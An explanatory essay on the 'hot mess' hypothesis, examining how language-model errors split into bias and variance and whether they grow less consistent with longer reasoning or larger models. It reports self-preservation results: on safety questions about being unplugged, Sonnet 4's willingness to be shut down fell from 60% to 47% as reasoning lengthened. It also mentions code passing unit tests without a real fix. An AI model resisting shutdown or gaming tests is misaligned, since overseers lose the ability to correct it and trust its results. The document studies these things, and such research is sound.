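A participant's choices in two rounds can contradict each other. In one round, for example, she can have up to 100 points in x or 50 in y, or any mixture on the straight line between these, and she chooses 20 in x and 40 in y. In another round the limits are reversed, and she chooses 40 in x and 20 in y.

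In the first round, she turned down 40 in x and 30 in y, which beats her second-round choice by ten points in y, so she apparently prefers her first-round choice to her second-round one. In the second round, she turned down 30 in x and 40 in y, which beats her first-round choice by ten points in x, so she also prefers her second-round choice to her first-round one. Her preferences go in a circle, like those of the traveller who kept paying for taxis, and no utility function that values extra points can produce both decisions.

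Choi and colleagues scored each participant by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction. In this example, each choice would have cost only 80% of the budget in the other round. Shrinking both budgets to 80% removes the contradiction, so the participant scores 0.8. Someone whose choices fit a utility function perfectly scores 1.

According to slides by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, the average score was 0.881 and the median was 0.930. The most consistent quarter had virtually no contradictions, scoring at least 0.998, and the least consistent tenth scored 0.676 or lower.

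Choi and colleagues found that people with more education were more consistent than people with less, the opposite of what we might expect if the hot mess hypothesis applied to differences between people. People with higher incomes were also more consistent, and the young were more consistent than the old. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after the researchers accounted for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Wealth depends on decisions made over many years, so this suggests that the test measured something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that consistency made people richer.

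Education isn't the same as intelligence, and it may just help people understand a graph of two accounts. *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* looked at cognitive skills more directly, in a sample of 1,000 trainee truck drivers. The more skilled trainees were more patient and more willing to take calculated risks. However, this is mainly evidence about their preferences, not their coherence, because an impatient person who always takes the smaller, earlier reward can be perfectly coherent.

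The Dutch result is therefore the more relevant of the two, and it counts against the broad claim as applied to differences between people. But it covers only 25 similar choices and doesn't show whether educated people stick to their goals for longer or waste less effort on conflicting ones. Choi and colleagues also note that people can make consistent choices by adopting a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem. Someone who always put the same number of points in each account would score a perfect 1 without considering the exchange rate.

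## How can an AI's errors be split into consistent and inconsistent ones?

The Dutch experiment measured people's consistency without assuming what they should choose. Sohl-Dickstein's claim is about errors, so testing it requires tasks with known answers. Hägele and colleagues gave language models such tasks, ran each one at least 30 times, and used a standard result from statistics to divide the total error into bias and variance.

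### Bias and variance in squared error

A woman who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale four times, and it reads 71, 73, 71 and 73. The errors are 1, 3, 1 and 3 kilograms, so the average squared error is (1 + 9 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The average reading is 72, which is two kilograms too high, so the squared bias is 4. Each reading is one kilogram away from the average, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and the variance add up to the average squared error.

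They always do. Call the right answer y, a single reading f and the average reading m. The error of a single reading is f − y, which equals (f − m) + (m − y). Squaring both sides gives:

(f − y)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average this over all the readings. The quantity m − y never changes, and f − m averages to zero because the readings above the average cancel those below it. The middle term therefore disappears, leaving:

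average of (f − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (f − m)²

error = bias² + variance

Variance makes up a fifth of this scale's error, so its error-incoherence is 0.2. A scale that always read 72 would score 0, and one that was right on average but varied between readings would score 1.

### What changes from one attempt to the next

In the textbook use of this formula, the training varies. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, describe the usual set-up, in which each prediction comes from a model trained on a different random sample of data. Other random parts of training can also vary, such as a neural network's starting weights. The variance then measures how much a prediction depends on these random differences in training.

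Hägele and colleagues instead take one trained model and vary what happens when somebody uses it. This affects which errors count as bias. If one training run produces a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and other runs don't, the textbook method counts the mistake as variance because it differs between models, whereas theirs counts it as bias because this model repeats it every time.

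Every attempt used a new random seed, so the model could pick different tokens. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the researchers also changed the example questions shown before the real one. They made three attempts with each of ten random sets of examples, for 30 attempts per question. To save computing time, they used only 100 MMLU questions per subject, or 5,700 in total.

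For programming, they used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, and ran each model 30 times on the whole set. They also made 30 attempts at each safety question. The small models they trained to imitate an optimizer always picked the most probable token, so the variation came from 4,096 different starting points instead.

Variance measured this way depends on the software's settings as well as on the model. One setting, the temperature, controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Hägele and colleagues used the recommended temperature of 0.6 for the Qwen3 models. At a temperature of zero, repeated attempts at the same prompt would be almost identical, so nearly all the error on that prompt would be bias.

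To check that 30 attempts were enough, they collected 100 attempts per GPQA question from o3-mini and recalculated the results from random subsets. The averages over all questions settled at around 30 attempts, but the figures for individual questions had not necessarily settled by then, because further attempts can turn up rare answers.

Small samples also tend to make measured error-incoherence slightly too low. According to *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, estimates based on simple frequencies are biased. With squared error and 30 independent attempts, the measured variance is on average one thirtieth too low, and the measured squared bias is too high by the same amount. The shortfall in variance may be larger on GPQA and MMLU, where groups of three attempts share their examples, but it can't exceed a tenth.

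### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice answers can be averaged if each is written as a list of numbers, one for each option. With four options, A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's list and the correct one. The derivation above works for each squared difference, so it also works for their sum.

If A is correct and a model answers B nine times in ten and A once, its average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) and its squared bias is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. An attempt that gives B has a squared distance of 0.02 from the average, and one that gives A has a squared distance of 1.62. The variance is therefore 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. The error-incoherence is 0.18 / (1.62 + 0.18) = 0.1, which is low because the model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten.

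A second model answers A 40% of the time and each of the other three options 20% of the time. Its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 and its variance is 0.72, so its error-incoherence is 0.6. The table adds two more models.

| How often the model answers A (correct), B, C and D | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10%, 90%, 0%, 0% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
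| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

When a model answers with a single letter, the error is twice the chance of a wrong answer, and the variance is the chance that two separate attempts give different letters. The model that is right 10% of the time and the one that is right 90% of the time have the same variance because they change their answers equally often. Their error-incoherence differs greatly because the more accurate model has almost no bias.

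### From one question to many

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors:

error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors)

This differs from averaging the questions' individual scores. If a model answers one question like the 10% row of the table and another like the 90% row, its error-incoherence is (0.18 + 0.18) / (1.8 + 0.2) = 0.18, whereas the simple average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5. The result is closer to the first question's score because that question produces nine times as much error. A question that the model always gets right has no effect.

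With 0/1 error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, bias and variance don't simply add up to the average error. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos defines both relative to the prediction that differs least from all the others. For squared error, that is the average. For 0/1 error, it is the most common answer, so the bias is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance is the chance of giving any other answer.

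Of the same two questions, the one the model usually gets right has a bias of 0, a variance of 0.1 and an error of 0.1. The one it usually gets wrong has a bias of 1 and the same variance, but an error of only 0.9. Variance reduces the error here because the model is right only when it departs from its usual answer. Over both questions, bias and variance add up to 1.2 while the total error is 1, so the ratio of variance to error isn't the share of the error that comes from variance.

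Domingos makes bias and variance add up to the 0/1 error by subtracting variance on questions where the usual answer is wrong. With more than two options, the correction is smaller because some departures from the usual answer only replace one wrong answer with another. Hägele and colleagues report bias and variance for 0/1 error separately but don't calculate error-incoherence from them. This omission matters little, since the Brier error of single-letter answers is twice the error rate.

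### Coding tasks and the chance that a rerun would succeed

Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that each test one piece of behaviour and either pass or fail. For every attempt at a SWE-bench task, Hägele and colleagues record 1 for each test the model's code passes and 0 for each test it fails. The target is 1 on every test. They average the squared differences from this target over the task's tests and split the result into bias and variance as before.

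This formula has a simple consequence that they don't derive. If a model's code passes a test with probability p, then:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

So for a single test, error-incoherence is just the pass rate. (It is undefined if the code always passes, because then there is no error to divide.)

Over many tests, error-incoherence is the sum of the chances that the code fails a test on one attempt and passes it on another, divided by the sum of the chances that it fails. This is the probability that, if we pick a failure at random and the model redoes the whole task, the new code will pass that test. Each task has the same total weight, so a failure in a task with 50 tests counts a tenth as much as a failure in a task with five.

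For example, suppose a model's code passes one test 90% of the time and never passes a second. Ten attempts will produce about 11 failures, one on the first test and ten on the second. Only the failure on the first test is likely to disappear on a rerun, with a 90% chance, so the error-incoherence is 0.9 / 11, or about 0.08.

A nearly perfect model can therefore have an error-incoherence close to 1. If its code passes every test 999 times in 1,000, it scores 0.999, because almost any failure would disappear on a second try. A model that fails every test every time scores 0.

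Two models can also have the same error-incoherence while failing at very different rates. Suppose both take the same 100 equally weighted tests. One passes each test half the time, so it fails about 50 per attempt. The other always passes 98 and passes the remaining two half the time, so it fails about one per attempt. Both have an error-incoherence of 0.5. Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that ignores the error rate, but whether it is the right measure for judging risk is a separate question.

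The measure also depends only on test results. If a model fails the same test every time, its error-incoherence for that test is 0, even if a different bug causes each failure. When a model reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour, the researchers recorded the test results as if it had left the original code unchanged, so repeated timeouts on a task count as the same error, however different the attempts were.

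### Answers given as probabilities

Hägele and colleagues' main measure for multiple-choice questions uses a third kind of error. They asked the frontier models to give a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so that the models could express uncertainty. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

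To split this error, they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the options. The bias is the divergence of the model's average answer from the correct one, and the variance is the average divergence of its individual answers from that average. (They still write "bias²", although nothing in this version is squared.)

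The "average" here is a geometric mean. Wood and colleagues explain that the right centre for this kind of split is the prediction with the smallest average loss relative to all the others. With KL divergence, that is the geometric mean of the probabilities for each option, rescaled so that the results add up to 1.

On a question where A is correct and B is wrong, a model might give A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 on one attempt, and 0.5 each on another. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.671 for A and √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.224 for B. Dividing each by their sum, about 0.894, gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. An ordinary average would give 0.7 and 0.3.

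The error is the average of −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.5, which is about 0.40. The bias is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, and the variance is −ln S, or about 0.11. The bias and variance add up to the error because dividing by S lowers the bias by −ln S, which is the variance. The error-incoherence is about 0.28, compared with 0.31 using the Brier score.

When a model's answers are probabilities, error-incoherence no longer equals the pass rate. A model that gives the correct answer A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3 on every attempt has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0 under both the Brier and KL versions. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has a Brier error-incoherence of 0.7. If a model gives the same uncertain probabilities every time, its error counts as bias, even if it doesn't favour a wrong answer.

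#### Single letters in the KL version

The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered with single letters. A single-letter answer gives every other option a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale the results.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what happens next. Write r for the share of attempts that give the right answer, c for the share that give the model's most common answer, and L for −ln(10⁻¹²), which is about 27.6. Then, approximately:

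- error = (1 − r)L
- bias = (c − r)L
- variance = (1 − c)L

If the most common answer is the right one, c equals r and the bias is zero. Error-incoherence is then close to 1, even if the model rarely makes a mistake. Graham and colleagues checked this by running made-up sets of nine answers through the original researchers' code. The last column of the table gives the Brier version.

| Answers out of nine (right, first wrong option, second wrong option) | KL error-incoherence | Brier error-incoherence |
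|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The two versions nearly agree when a model keeps giving one wrong answer, but they differ widely when its answers are scattered. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both, but a score of 0.9 in one version doesn't mean the same as 0.9 in the other.

Over a set of questions, the KL score for single letters is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. The score can therefore rise without the model changing its answers any more often. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 20 questions. It gets 15 of the questions right nine times out of ten, and on each of the other five it gives the same wrong answer every time. Then 15 attempts differ from its usual answer and 65 are wrong, so it scores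 about 0.23. If a better model always gets those five questions right and is otherwise the same, 15 attempts differ from its usual answer and the same 15 are wrong, so it scores about 1.

### What the method takes for granted

All these versions need a known right answer. For multiple-choice safety questions, Hägele and colleagues used the answer that the test's creators labelled as aligned. When they removed the options and let models answer in their own words, they had no target to measure bias against, so they could calculate a variance but not an error-incoherence. To calculate the variance, they used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how widely the lists were spread.

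They also assume that the answer key contains no mistakes. The full textbook formula has a third term, for noise in the answers themselves, which they set to zero. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer will appear biased.

Even a correct answer key may not capture what people want. If a model passes a unit test without fixing the software, its measured error is zero. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into goal misspecification and the model's average departure from its training objective. To measure misspecification, researchers need a target that reflects what the developers intended.

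## Do failures become less consistent when models think and act for longer?

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model spends reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance. They call this their most robust finding. It held on every kind of task they tried and in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The pattern is well supported, but it is much less clear that longer thinking causes it.

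### Sorting questions by length

Reasoning length here means the number of tokens a model writes, or actions it takes, before its final answer. For each model, the researchers averaged this length over all attempts at each question. They then sorted the questions by this average, divided them into groups of equal size and calculated error-incoherence for each group.

On GPQA's science questions, error-incoherence rose with length in every model family, though more steeply in some than in others. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence, and it rose at almost the same rate, even though the larger models got more answers right. On both GPQA and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, length predicted a Qwen3 model's error-incoherence better than model size did.

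For the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, length meant the number of actions. The models worked in a simple loop of thinking, running a command and reading the output. Error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply in o3-mini. It started higher in o4-mini and rose more gently. Counting tokens instead of actions gave similar trends.

The safety questions came from the human-written part of a collection called Model-Written Evals. One is whether the model is okay with being unplugged now that its developers have built a better assistant. On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence again rose with length. But the results were noisier than on the other tasks, and the plots leave out sets of questions with no noticeable trend, so this is weaker support than GPQA or SWE-bench provides. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost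 every attempt, though the researchers picked that example because it was among the most variable.

The researchers also asked the safety questions without multiple-choice options and measured only how much the answers varied in meaning. This variation grew with reasoning length on nearly all sets of questions. But answers can differ in meaning without being wrong. For example, a model might accept being unplugged every time but give a different good reason each time.

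### Harder questions and more mistakes

Models reason for longer on questions they find harder, and in these experiments accuracy generally fell as length rose. Human ratings of a GPQA question's difficulty predicted length poorly, but different models tended to reason longest on the same questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that on a set of maths problems, unusually long reasoning was a strong sign of failure in DeepSeek-R1 but a weak one in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which still got 84.4% right in the longest tenth of its answers.

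One reader of the blog summary considered the main finding trivial. The reader argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks but have no reason to be more misaligned on them, so mistakes must make up a larger share of the error.

This assumes that mistakes are always inconsistent. Suppose a model's code fails each of ten tests half the time on an easy task, and fails all ten every time on a hard task. The model makes twice as many mistakes on the hard task on average, but its error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0 because it fails the same tests on every run. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so making the test harder always lowers it.

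The trend could therefore have gone the other way. On GPQA, bias and variance both rose with length, but variance rose faster. The frontier models answered with probabilities, so a model that had no idea could have avoided variance by giving each of the four options 25% on every attempt, and its error would have counted entirely as bias. Instead, the models' answers varied more with length.

The objection is right, though, that bias in these experiments includes any mistake a model keeps making, such as a misremembered fact. Comparing bias with variance on exam questions therefore doesn't compare misaligned goals with honest mistakes.

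### Long and short attempts at the same question

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length, into about 15 shorter and 15 longer ones, and calculated error-incoherence for each half. On SWE-bench, they measured length by number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench.

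For example, a model's short attempts might always get one question right and always give the same wrong answer to another, while its long attempts get each question right half the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. Accuracy is 50% either way, but error-incoherence on the Brier measure is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones. It is harder to predict which questions the long attempts will get wrong.

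The split shows that differences between questions can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't show that length itself makes errors less consistent, because the researchers didn't choose which attempts would be long. Something that happened during an attempt, such as a mistake early on, may have made it both longer and less predictable.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that this often happens. *Re²* (2026) collected 128 responses to each problem and found that the longer ones typically followed a serious early mistake, from which the model rarely recovered. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), coding models that were failing fell into repetitive debugging loops that used many tokens without fixing the error.

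An attempt's length may also reflect the approach the model chose. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of about −0.25 between length and accuracy in a small Qwen3 model, but the correlation fell to roughly zero when comparing only attempts that followed the same plan. This result concerns accuracy rather than consistency, but the choice of approach could affect both. If a model occasionally tries an unusual approach, those attempts may run long and also end in unusual answers.

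*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds that length makes little difference to accuracy on questions a model almost always or almost never gets right. Length matters mainly on questions the model can sometimes solve, where accuracy is highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt. Because a model's answers to these questions also vary, the questions would contribute heavily to any difference between the two halves.

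*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts would end in more varied answers no matter who made them. A short plausible argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can justify more. This explanation is plausible for GPQA. It fits SWE-bench less well, because the model there is writing code rather than defending one of four options, though a longer run does give it more chances to break something that already worked.

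There is also some evidence that inconsistency builds up during a task, as the theory of accumulating errors predicts. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) examined 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as Gmail and BigQuery. A typical task took about 20 rounds of tool use. Lee identified the tools used in most of the successful runs of each task, then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task.

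The successful runs stayed closer to the usual set of tools than the failed runs did. This difference was undetectable in the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. After a model called an unusual tool, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to also be unusual. This looks more like gradual drift than one early mistake. But Lee's measure covers only which tools a model used, so an early mistake might not show up until later. A model that misread a file in its second step, for example, could keep using the right tools for some time.

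### Making models think for longer

Deliberately varying length is a better test of whether it causes inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA with reasoning budgets, which limit how much a model may reason. The OpenAI models have low, medium and high settings, and Sonnet 4's budgets ranged from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

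Attempts that happened to run long had less consistent errors, but allowing a model to think for longer usually made its errors slightly more consistent. The researchers emphasise that the first effect is much larger. Its size doesn't show that running longer causes less consistent errors, because the researchers changed only the thinking budget and did not set how long each attempt ran.

They suspect that larger budgets help because models correct themselves. To check, they counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, relative to the length of their reasoning. On GPQA, this rate had no clear relationship with error-incoherence. On MMLU, a higher rate was associated with higher error-incoherence, perhaps because the models were doubting answers that were already right.

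In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ended their reasoning with the word "Wait" each time it appeared. They tested three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On grade-school maths, the smallest got 82.2% of problems right with its normal 385 tokens of reasoning and 87.3% with 1,100 tokens, but only 70.3% with about 16,000.

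Its answers also became much more varied. The researchers measured this using entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and about 2.8 (with natural logarithms) if it spreads its answers evenly over 16 possibilities. Entropy rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early improvement was an illusion caused by this variation. A darts player whose throws cluster to the left of the bullseye will hit it more often if her aim becomes slightly less steady, but not if it becomes wild. The comparison seems to fit maths problems less well, because they have so many possible answers that random variation would seldom produce the right one. Some of the early improvement probably came from models correcting their mistakes. The later decline is better evidence that extra thinking can cause inconsistency, but only in small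 models that had already tried to stop. As Hägele and colleagues point out, adding words to a model's reasoning may not resemble what happens when it thinks for a long time without intervention.

Longer reasoning can also make errors more systematic. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which extra reasoning would hurt performance. In one, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. If a model applies the same mistaken theory to many students, its errors are consistent.

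Questions about survival showed a similar shift. As Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which it was willing to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. If it answered every two-option question at those rates, its Brier error-incoherence would fall from 0.60 to 0.47, because the unwanted answer would be more typical. But this was an exception. In OpenAI's o3, willingness rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend in any model.

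On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning hurt performance more consistently when models chose how long to think than when the prompt set a budget. In the shortest answers, models worked through the clues methodically, while in the longest they often tried every possible arrangement and kept questioning deductions they had already made. This suggests that how a model uses extra tokens matters more than how many it uses. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly distinguishes overthinking that is merely wasteful from overthinking that turns correct answers into wrong ones.

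### Combining several attempts

Ensembling reduces inconsistency more reliably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 answers, then measured how much the averages varied across ten separate groups of the same size.

Averaging more answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to their number and left bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. Suppose a single answer has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.02, the total error from 0.4 to 0.22, and error-incoherence to about 0.09. Averaging more answers cannot reduce the error below 0.2, because the bias remains.

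Ensembling can also be a better use of computing power than one long attempt. Ghosal and colleagues gave their smallest model about 16,000 tokens per maths problem. Using them all on one line of thought reduced accuracy by 11.8 percentage points compared with normal reasoning, while splitting them among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1 points.

The errors that remain are the ones a model makes repeatedly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on maths problems built from templates, changing only the values in each problem. Failures were concentrated on a small number of values, and this concentration became more pronounced as more samples filtered out the random failures. A majority vote can even make repeated errors more frequent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over enough samples will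 produce that answer almost every time.

Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling is also hard to use when a model acts in the world, because it often can't undo its actions and try again. A programmer can get round this by letting the model work on ten copies of the code and keeping the best one, but that isn't possible when the model is dealing with a customer or running a power station.

Lee suggests watching a run and restarting it if it begins to drift. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual tools by the three-quarter mark would raise the success rate of those runs by 8.8 percentage points. But this too works only if someone can undo or safely ignore what the model has already done.

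### Evidence from newer models

Several 2026 studies report that models' errors are mostly systematic, which seems to contradict the hot mess paper. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies and the paper measure different things.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that models' wrong answers were often concentrated on a single option, especially in models built for reasoning. But this finding doesn't account for how often the models were right. If a model answers correctly in 27 of 30 attempts and chooses B in the other three, all its wrong answers are the same, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9.

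*MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, using two versions of the documents for each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 10.7. The study concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

These ratios don't establish that. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other ten right on any attempt. After an error, the chance of a second error on the same question is 50%, because the question must be one of the ten. After a correct answer, it is about 2.6%, because the question is probably one of the 90. The ratio is 19, higher than Gemini's, even though every error is a matter of luck. A high ratio shows that errors are concentrated on certain questions,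 but not that the model will repeat them.

The length of a model's reasoning may also have no effect on other kinds of coherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether frontier models' probability estimates were consistent with one another under the laws of probability. When a change in a question's wording led a model to reason for longer, its estimates were neither more nor less coherent.

Lee's data are harder to reconcile with the hot mess paper. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three completed runs, 65% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results. There were 5,237 failed runs, and 4,455 of them came from combinations that never succeeded. If we pick a failed run at random and then another run by the same model on the same task, the second run succeeds only about 10% of the time. If we treat each task as a single test, that rate corresponds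 to an error-incoherence of about 0.1.

Error-incoherence could still rise with length from such a low level, so this doesn't contradict the trend. The blog summary's stronger claim is that failures on difficult problems requiring long reasoning or action tend to be predominantly incoherent, but most failures on Lee's tasks came from tasks that the model failed in every run. The best model succeeded in only 38.6% of its runs, so many of the tasks may have been too hard. Some of these repeated failures may also have had different causes, which can't be seen from pass-or-fail scores.

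## Do failures become less consistent as models grow more capable?

Because the hot mess hypothesis is about intelligence, the most important test is whether a more capable model fails less consistently than a weaker one at the same task. Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found mixed results. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed flat or rose noisily with size. It rose most clearly in very small models that the researchers trained on an artificial problem.

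### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The main comparison uses the Qwen3 models, which share an architecture but vary in size, up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers call size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence". Training also matters. In their tests, accuracy rose faster with size in models trained to reason.

The researchers sorted MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about each one, then divided them into equal-sized groups. Models of every size tended to reason longest, and do worst, on the same questions, so the researchers treated the groups as levels of difficulty.

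Accuracy improved with model size in every group of questions, and it improved fastest in the hardest group. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank faster than bias on easy questions and more slowly on the hardest. The invented figures below show how error-incoherence can either fall or rise when bias halves.

| Questions | Model | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
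|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 12 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Easy | Large | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Hard | Small | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Hard | Large | 20 | 48 | 0.71 |

The large model has less error of both kinds in both groups, so a rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean the model has become more erratic overall.

The pattern was similar on GPQA's science questions. The researchers also tested Google's Gemma3 and Meta's Llama3, prompting them to reason before answering because they hadn't been trained to. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence again tended to rise with model size, except in Llama3 on MMLU. But according to RobertM's critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest.

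Unreadable answers complicate the Gemma3 and Llama3 results. When one of these models gave no answer that the software could read, the researchers recorded a probability of 25% for each option. In the KL version of the measure, that adds about 1.4 units of error, while a wrong letter adds about 27.6. If small models produced more unreadable answers than large ones, some of the difference between sizes would come from formatting.

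Reasoning length predicted the Qwen3 models' error-incoherence better than model size did. The larger models reasoned for about as long as the small ones, so size wasn't affecting incoherence by changing reasoning length.

Sorting the questions by the length of the largest model's reasoning may exaggerate the contrast between easy and hard questions. If a question happens to draw long reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter model but not from smaller ones, it goes into the hardest group and makes the largest model look unusually inconsistent there. The easiest group will likewise contain too many questions that are easy for this particular model. The largest model would then seem more consistent than the others on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones, even if size had no effect. Questions that need long reasoning from one model tend to need it from the others, which limits this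 problem but doesn't remove it. Sorting by the reasoning length of a model outside the comparison would be safer.

### How rising accuracy changes the measure

Larger models are more accurate, and a gain in accuracy can raise or lower error-incoherence, depending on which questions the model improves on. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with one tempting wrong option. It always gets the first wrong and gets the second right half the time. We can use the Brier score to compare two improved versions of this model.

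| Model | First question right | Second question right | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 50% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Improved on the first question | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Improved on the second question | 0% | 100% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both improved models are right half the time, but errors have become less consistent in one and more consistent in the other. The first now sometimes solves a problem it used to get wrong every time. The second no longer makes occasional mistakes, so its only remaining error is one it always makes.

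There is a simple rule for small improvements. If a model gets a question right with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its error on that question is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Raising p slightly removes some error, and variance makes up a share of 2p − 1 of what it removes. Error-incoherence over the whole set falls only if this share is greater than the current error-incoherence, which means that p must be greater than:

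(1 + error-incoherence) / 2

When error-incoherence is 0.5, for example, an improvement lowers it only on questions that the model already gets right more than 75% of the time. Below that level, getting better makes the measure go up. (If p is less than a half, 2p − 1 is negative, because the improvement adds variance.)

As models grow, they go from never solving a typical question to solving it sometimes, and then always. In a group that also includes some questions every model fails, error-incoherence first rises and then falls. The hardest questions may be in the rising stage and the easy ones in the falling stage, which would explain both Qwen3 trends without any special effect of intelligence on coherence. If so, error-incoherence on today's hardest questions should eventually fall too, as models learn to answer most of them reliably. Earlier research that Hägele and colleagues cite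 found a similar curve in neural networks, where variance can increase with size before it declines.

A user who gives a large model a problem at the edge of its ability should still expect different answers on different attempts. But the trend may depend on how close the questions are to that edge rather than on how capable the model is. A better test would compare how often a small model and a large one repeat their failures on questions where they are equally accurate.

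#### A different measure of the same models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) also found that variance makes up a growing share of the error as Qwen3 models get larger, though it defined variance differently. Over 58 biographies, the study compared each smaller model with the 32-billion-parameter version by taking the difference in the log probability they gave each possible next token. It counted the square of the average difference as bias, and the spread of the differences across possible tokens as variance. Both shrank between the 1.7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, but variance's share of the error rose from 31% to 49%.

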